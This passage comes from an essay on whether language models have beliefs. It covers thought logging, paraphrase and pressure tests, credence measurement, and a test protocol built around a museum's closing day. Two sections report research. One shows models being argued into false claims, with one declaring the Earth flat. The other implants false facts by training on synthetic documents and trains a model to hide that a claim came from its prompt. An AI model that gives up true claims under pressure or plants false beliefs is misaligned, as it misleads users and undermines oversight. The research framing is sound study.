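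The evidence on action is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because a model that behaves very differently after a small change of wording may have no unified goals. Coding agents plan and act over many steps, but they get their goals from users and often start each session with no memory of the last. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the variation comes from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. If the second reply is right, we can't learn a model's beliefs from its statements and have to rely more on its inner states, and we're still unsure how well truth probes read those. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless think representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, because researchers can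 inspect all of a model's activations.

### Thought logging

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems without first settling whether they have beliefs. He uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for a wider class of states that includes a thermostat's goal and the map-like representations of a mouse. A system can have these states without having a mind. He calls the search for them propositional interpretability. Identifying active concepts is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

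His central challenge is thought logging, or building a system that records another system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A more ambitious log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them.

Current methods offer only parts of such a log. To train an ordinary probe, researchers have to choose a proposition in advance and know when it is true. The probe can then detect belief-like states, but it is not obvious that it can detect goals. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes can assemble propositions from separately detected parts, but only propositions of a few fixed kinds. Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, are small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a short list of features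 from a very large vocabulary. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and only about 100 were active at a time. Such a list is closer to a log of concepts than of propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more recent method, the activation oracle, a language model trained to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An oracle can answer questions that its designers did not anticipate, which makes it a more natural starting point for a thought log than a probe for a single proposition. If an oracle answered that a model believes the key is in the chest, researchers would still need to check that answer, for example by changing the relevant activations and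 seeing whether the model looked somewhere else.

The entries in such a log would be sentences, but Chalmers says that propositional interpretability does not require the system to have a language of thought, or even to be built around beliefs and desires. In the format he borrows from Lewis, each entry gives a time, a degree of belief or desire, and a sentence expressing the proposition. If a robot represented the river and the mountain on an inner map, the log could record a credence of 0.9 that the river is north of the mountain. He expects that some contents will not fit any sentence we have, and that we may need new notation to record them.

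## Evidence that would count against attributing beliefs

Suppose someone says a language model believes Paris is the capital of France. When the model answers "Lyon", this person says it was playing a character. When it books a hotel in Lyon for a traveller who wanted to stay in the capital, they say it meant to mislead the traveller. Either excuse could be true, and we often make similar ones for people. But if this person would accept an excuse for anything the model did, the attribution would be consistent with any behaviour, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

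An excuse for the answer "Lyon" should therefore have consequences we can check. If the model was playing a character, it should go back to "Paris" when the game ends. If it meant to mislead the traveller, we should be able to find something it stood to gain. If these predictions fail too, the answer counts against attributing the belief.

A failure is weaker evidence against a belief when people who hold the belief often fail in the same way. Suppose that people who know a fact get a question about it wrong 2 percent of the time, while people who don't know it get it wrong 50 percent of the time. A wrong answer is then 25 times as likely from someone without the belief. If the question is so confusing that people who know the fact get it wrong 40 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.25, and a wrong answer is very weak evidence. Asking how many animals Moses took on the Ark is confusing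 in this way.

The more widespread a model's failures are, the more beliefs they count against. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself about which element is two places to the right of manganese, which was evidence against attributing one belief to it. Similar failures across the periodic table would suggest that it had no stable beliefs about the positions of elements, but it could still have beliefs about capital cities. To conclude that a model has no beliefs, we would need failures on nearly every subject, including the easiest ones, or a general reason why nothing about the model could amount to a belief.

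### Answers that change without new evidence

The simplest test is to ask the same question in different words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses paraphrases that the researchers checked for sameness of meaning and removes randomness from the models' choice of tokens, so neither a difference in meaning nor chance can explain a changed answer. Models frequently answered the original question correctly and a paraphrase wrongly, and in many cases they did the reverse.

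Average scores can hide changes in a model's answers when the wording of a question changes. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings may have answered the same 80 correctly both times. It may also have got 20 right only in the first wording and another 20 only in the second, so that 40 of its answers depended on the wording.

On moral questions, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found more consistency. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged ten scenarios in two wordings each, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for 100 pairs at the same rate of agreement. The researchers also varied people's demographic details in ten other scenarios. GPT-5.5's verdict changed in two of them when it answered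 immediately and in one when it reasoned first. These changes are harder to interpret than changes after rewording, because a model might have a stable belief, perhaps an objectionable one, that the detail matters.

People are inconsistent too. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a talk where an audience member objected to using the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. Millière and Buckner point out that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Language models have the same bias, so a model that reasons badly about an implausible conclusion may be making the same kind of mistake as a person who has beliefs.

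### Pressure without evidence

A harder test is to argue with a model without giving it evidence about the claim. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five claims that a model should be reluctant to give up: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five separate conversations for each model and claim. They appealed to friendship, argued that a model cannot really know what it has only learned from data, exploited earlier concessions, and criticised the way the model argued.

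Every model could be led to stop rejecting a false claim, and the 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns. One version of DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to "be vulnerable". Some of the newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted appeals to friendship but eventually yielded to sceptical arguments. They admitted that they could not verify their own reasoning, then accepted that they could not reject the false claim either.

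Sokol and colleagues conclude that these were not core beliefs, meaning beliefs that a believer holds on to even without an answer to the argument against them. This is a narrower claim than saying the models had no beliefs. One failure in five conversations was enough to count against a model, and refusing to say whether the Earth is round was a failure, just like saying that it is flat. The results therefore show that someone can talk these models out of a claim, but not how often that would happen.

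Some models may also have stated the false claim only because the script told them to, plainly and without caveats. The researchers excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. One could later ask the model, in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it planned the route on a globe, it would not be relying on its earlier claim that the Earth is flat.

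They did not test people in the same conversations, but they predict that people would admit they had no answer and keep the belief anyway more often than the models did, much as students who cannot refute scepticism about the external world still look before crossing the road. If people abandoned their beliefs as often as the models, the failures would be much weaker evidence against attributing beliefs to the models.

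### Measuring credences

Researchers often ask how confident a model is instead of whether it believes something. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers attribute confidence to a model, they generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model's credences. They think it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they warn that even if models do, the usual methods might fail to measure them.

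One way to measure a model's credence is to ask it for a number, but its answer is partly random, so a single report is unreliable. Another is to ask a question many times and count the answers. If 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, researchers might infer a credence of about 0.95. A third is to use the probability the model gives to the token "True", although a token is not a proposition.

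Counting answers has the further problem that the result depends on a setting called temperature, which the user can choose. The model divides its score for each possible token, x, by the temperature, T, before applying softmax, so the probability of token k is:

p(k) = e^(x(k)/T) ÷ the sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens

Suppose "Yes" has a score of 2, "No" has a score of 1, and every other token is too unlikely to matter.

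| Temperature | How often the model says "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 percent |
| 1 | 73 percent |
| 2 | 62 percent |

The model's weights are the same in all three rows, so its lasting credence should be too. Some systems also sample only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 70 percent and a temperature of 1, "Yes" would be the only token in the group, so the model would always output "Yes".

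Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, and leaving all tokens available. But they point out that we would still need a reason to think the frequency of an answer matches a credence. In people, it often doesn't. Someone who is 73 percent sure it will rain might, if asked a hundred times whether they expect rain, say "yes" every time.

Smolin and Wilder also used a temperature of 1, but treated each answer as an imperfect sign of a credence rather than as the credence itself. They also checked whether a model's choices contained information about the right answer that was missing from its inferred credence, which would mean the attribution had left out something the model was acting on. For capable models, there was typically little of this information, which supports using credences to describe them. However, Keeling and Street use "credence" to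 mean an inner state that helps cause behaviour, and successful prediction doesn't establish that such a state exists.

### Acceptance and role-play

A model could rely on a claim without believing it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer might accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case, but not when deciding whether to lend the client money.

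Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, ask how we could rule out that language models have only acceptances. On the account they use, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. An acceptance can influence what a model says on many subjects and has to be fairly coherent with other acceptances, so a state could come close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards without being a belief. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones would not reveal the difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the evidence and the stakes, and to test models with different training, prompts, tools and earlier conversations.

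A change in behavior when the stakes change doesn't by itself count against belief, because ordinary believers respond to stakes too. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.9 that the key is in the chest. Checking first takes one minute, and going ahead without checking wastes L minutes if the key isn't there. Going ahead wastes 0.1 × L minutes on average, so the robot should check whenever L is above 10. Checking in those cases doesn't show that it merely accepts the claim. But suppose it goes ahead during an inventory, when a mistake would waste 50 minutes, and checks when someone needs the key and a mistake would waste only 5. If minutes matter equally in both tasks, no single credence explains both choices, because going ahead requires a credence of at least 0.98 and checking requires one of at most 0.8. The robot's reliance on the claim would then depend on its purpose, as the lawyer's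 does.

Smolin and Wilder's bets are a limited version of this test. A single credence predicted capable models' choices well, which is some evidence against mere acceptance. But the stakes were imaginary, and the researchers did not set out to vary the purpose for which a model relied on a claim.

A fragmented believer also behaves differently in different contexts. Jack's answers depend on whether the question contains a name or an apartment number, not on his purpose. The lawyer relies on the client's innocence for some purposes and not others, however we word the question. We therefore have to vary the purpose and the wording separately to tell acceptance from fragmentation.

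Role-play is another possible explanation for what looks like belief. An actor who plays a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat but needn't rely on it for anything outside the play. Similarly, in an example from Chalmers, someone may suppose that it is raining to conclude that the match will be cancelled if it is. We can test for role-play by ending the role and checking whether the model still relies on the claim. Telling a model to "say what you really think" may only give it another role, so it is better to set a new task that mentions neither the role nor the claim.

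Friedman and Duede recommend starting from behaviour in varied settings and then looking for the mechanisms behind it. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would be unlikely to discover flight. They think researchers could answer many practical questions about language models without settling whether the models have mental states, though a representationalist will still want to examine the models' internal workings.

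### Implanting false facts

If a model accepts a false claim only because the prompt contains it, it should give that claim up more easily than one it believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. It uses 24 claims, implanted one at a time, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. The first method puts the claim in a persuasive prompt. The second edits the model's weights directly, as ROME does. The third trains the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another model wrote as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

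One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. They then challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

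Direct editing usually changed one aspect of the claim without producing a coherent belief. Models given the claim in their prompt used it in other tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, whereas models trained on the documents used it and usually defended it. Up to 1,200 tokens of further thought made little difference to a reasoning model trained in the same way. Training was less successful with claims that contradict basic science. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, so their scores don't show how often a model had no settled view.

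They also examined the models' internals with standard truth probes, which classified most implanted claims as true, except the most obviously false ones, whether the claims came from the prompt or from training. The prompted models therefore passed this test even though they gave up the claims under pressure. In a smaller model, the researchers trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from implanted truths and ordinary facts. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the trained-in ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A model does not necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that a probe can detect. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been detecting a trace of that.

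Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make claims in the prompt work like claims learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document, and then put new false claims in the prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim and never named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time. When it went along with a claim, it almost always cited the prompt, as someone might who accepts a claim without believing it. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

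Naming a source is a weak sign of disbelief, since people often remember where they learned something. The researchers also trained a version of the model directly not to mention the prompt. This training raised the rate further but, as they point out, made the measure harder to trust. So they translated activations from the model's middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, a false claim produced more of these words than no claim did. In the trained models, a false claim produced no more of them than a true claim did. But when a user pushed back, the trained models still gave up their claims more often than models trained on a single claim.

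### Idle states, rival beliefs and simpler explanations

A probe may detect a state that carries the right information but doesn't affect the model's output, like the heat and humidity unit with its output wire cut. This finding alone doesn't show that the model lacks the belief, because another state might be the belief. But if language models turned out to have no representations that meet the four standards, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would probably not be very useful to say that models have beliefs. An interpretationist could reply that the attributions would still be useful as long as they predicted what the models did.

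We might also find that a different belief predicts the same behaviour. A model that believes most people think Paris is the capital of France may give the same answers as one that believes Paris is the capital. To tell them apart, we need to test the model on subjects where popular opinion is wrong. If it repeats the popular error when asked for the truth, and also relies on the error when it acts, a belief about popular opinion doesn't fully explain its behaviour. We would have to add that the model treats popular opinion as true, which is close to saying that it believes the error.

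A simpler explanation of a model's behavior might not need beliefs. For example, Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a basic language model only generates likely text. Lederman and Mahowald reply that anyone who denies that models have beliefs, desires and intentions must provide an equally powerful explanation of what models do. Sometimes such an explanation is available. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. If a model says that a kilogram of metal weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers, its familiarity with the riddle explains the mistake better than a belief that one equals two.

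This explanation works for the riddle because it predicts which questions will cause trouble. "It outputs likely text" is much less helpful for predicting what a model will output next about a particular person. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", because this makes sense of the rest of the conversation and is easier than describing what the weights predispose the model to output. Shanahan considers this a loose way of speaking, but an interpretationist would say the attribution is literally true if it predicts well enough.

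### Which findings count against which theories

A finding counts directly against attributing a belief to a network if it shows that the network lacks something a theory treats as part of belief. It counts indirectly if it only makes the network less likely to have that thing.

| Finding | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism | Representationalism, any format | Language of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
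| Answers change with wording or persona, without new evidence | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Obvious consequences do not follow | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Assertions do not guide action | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| An inner state tracks the truth but does no work | None | None | Direct, for that state | Direct, for that state |
| A rival attribution predicts equally well | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
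| A simpler explanation without belief predicts equally well | None | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| The system has no sentence-like inner states | None | None | None | Direct |

For representationalists, the three behavioural failures are only indirect evidence against a belief, because a model could have the right inner state and sometimes fail to use it, perhaps because it was deceiving someone. If the failures were widespread, the most likely explanation would be that no state had the right role. For dispositionalists, a simpler explanation of the behaviour doesn't count against a belief, because a system with the right pattern of dispositions has the belief whatever explains the pattern, which is why Block's machine is a problem for them. A rival attribution that has predicted equally well so far does matter to them, because it leaves open what the system would do in untested situations.

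A lack of inner sentences counts against attributing beliefs to a network only on the language of thought theory, because the other three theories don't require beliefs to have a particular format. If the network passed every other test, one could instead conclude that the language of thought theory is wrong about belief.

### Testing one attribution

Suppose we want to know whether a language model that can browse the web and book tickets believes that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays. Before testing the model, we should write down which results would count against its having this belief, and give the same test to people who know the museum is closed on Tuesdays. Their results would show how many mistakes to expect from someone who has the belief.

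1. **Paraphrases.** Ask in about 100 ways that people have checked for sameness of meaning, such as "Which day is the Louvre closed?" and "Could I see the *Mona Lisa* on a Tuesday?" Use a new conversation each time, and repeat each question so that random variation doesn't look like an effect of wording. Include several personas, but none whose character would be wrong about museums.
2. **Inferences.** Ask for plans that depend on the closing day without mentioning it. A visitor who has only Tuesday and Wednesday in Paris should go to the Louvre on Wednesday. As a control, ask for the same plan with a museum that opens every day.
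3. **Actions.** Have the model buy tickets, once for a single visitor with a free refund and once for 300 pupils with no refund. It may check the museum's website before the expensive purchase, as a careful believer would. Then change the purpose while keeping the cost of a mistake the same, for example from booking a real visit to planning a scene in a novel.
4. **Counter-evidence.** In one conversation, insist without giving a reason that the museum is closed on Wednesdays. In another, argue that a model can never know anything. In a third, provide an official notice that the closing day has moved to Wednesday. Only the notice should change the model's mind, and its plans and bookings should change along with its answers. If it then learns that the notice was a forgery, it should go back to Tuesday.
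5. **Inner states.** Look for activations that carry the closing day, alter them to indicate Wednesday, and see whether answers, plans and bookings all change. Then test whether the museum and the day are separate parts that the model can recombine, for example by replacing only the museum.

| Theory | Result that would lead its supporters to withdraw the attribution |
|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | The model fails the first four tests much more often than people who know the closing day, and neither a role nor a competing aim accounts for the failures |
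| Interpretationism | The belief predicts new plans and bookings no better than a rival belief or an explanation that mentions no beliefs |
| Representationalism | After a thorough search, no state or combination of states both carries the closing day and guides the model's answers, plans and bookings |
| Language of thought | Such a state exists, but it has no separable parts that the model's processes combine by grammatical rules |

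A model might correctly answer every question about a museum's Tuesday closure and then book a Tuesday visit because the booking form suggested that date. People make this mistake too, so one such booking would hardly count against the belief that the museum is closed on Tuesdays. If the model kept booking Tuesdays, even after writing in its own plan that the museum would be closed, dispositionalists would have to say that it was, at best, in between having the belief and lacking it. An interpretationist might explain the bookings better by saying that the model wants to finish the form as quickly as possible, and could test this by changing the suggested date.

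Failing all five tests would be evidence that the model lacks one belief about one museum. To find out whether it has stable beliefs about opening hours, we would have to repeat the tests with many museums, chosen before seeing any results. Even if the model failed on all of those, it might still believe that Paris is the capital of France.
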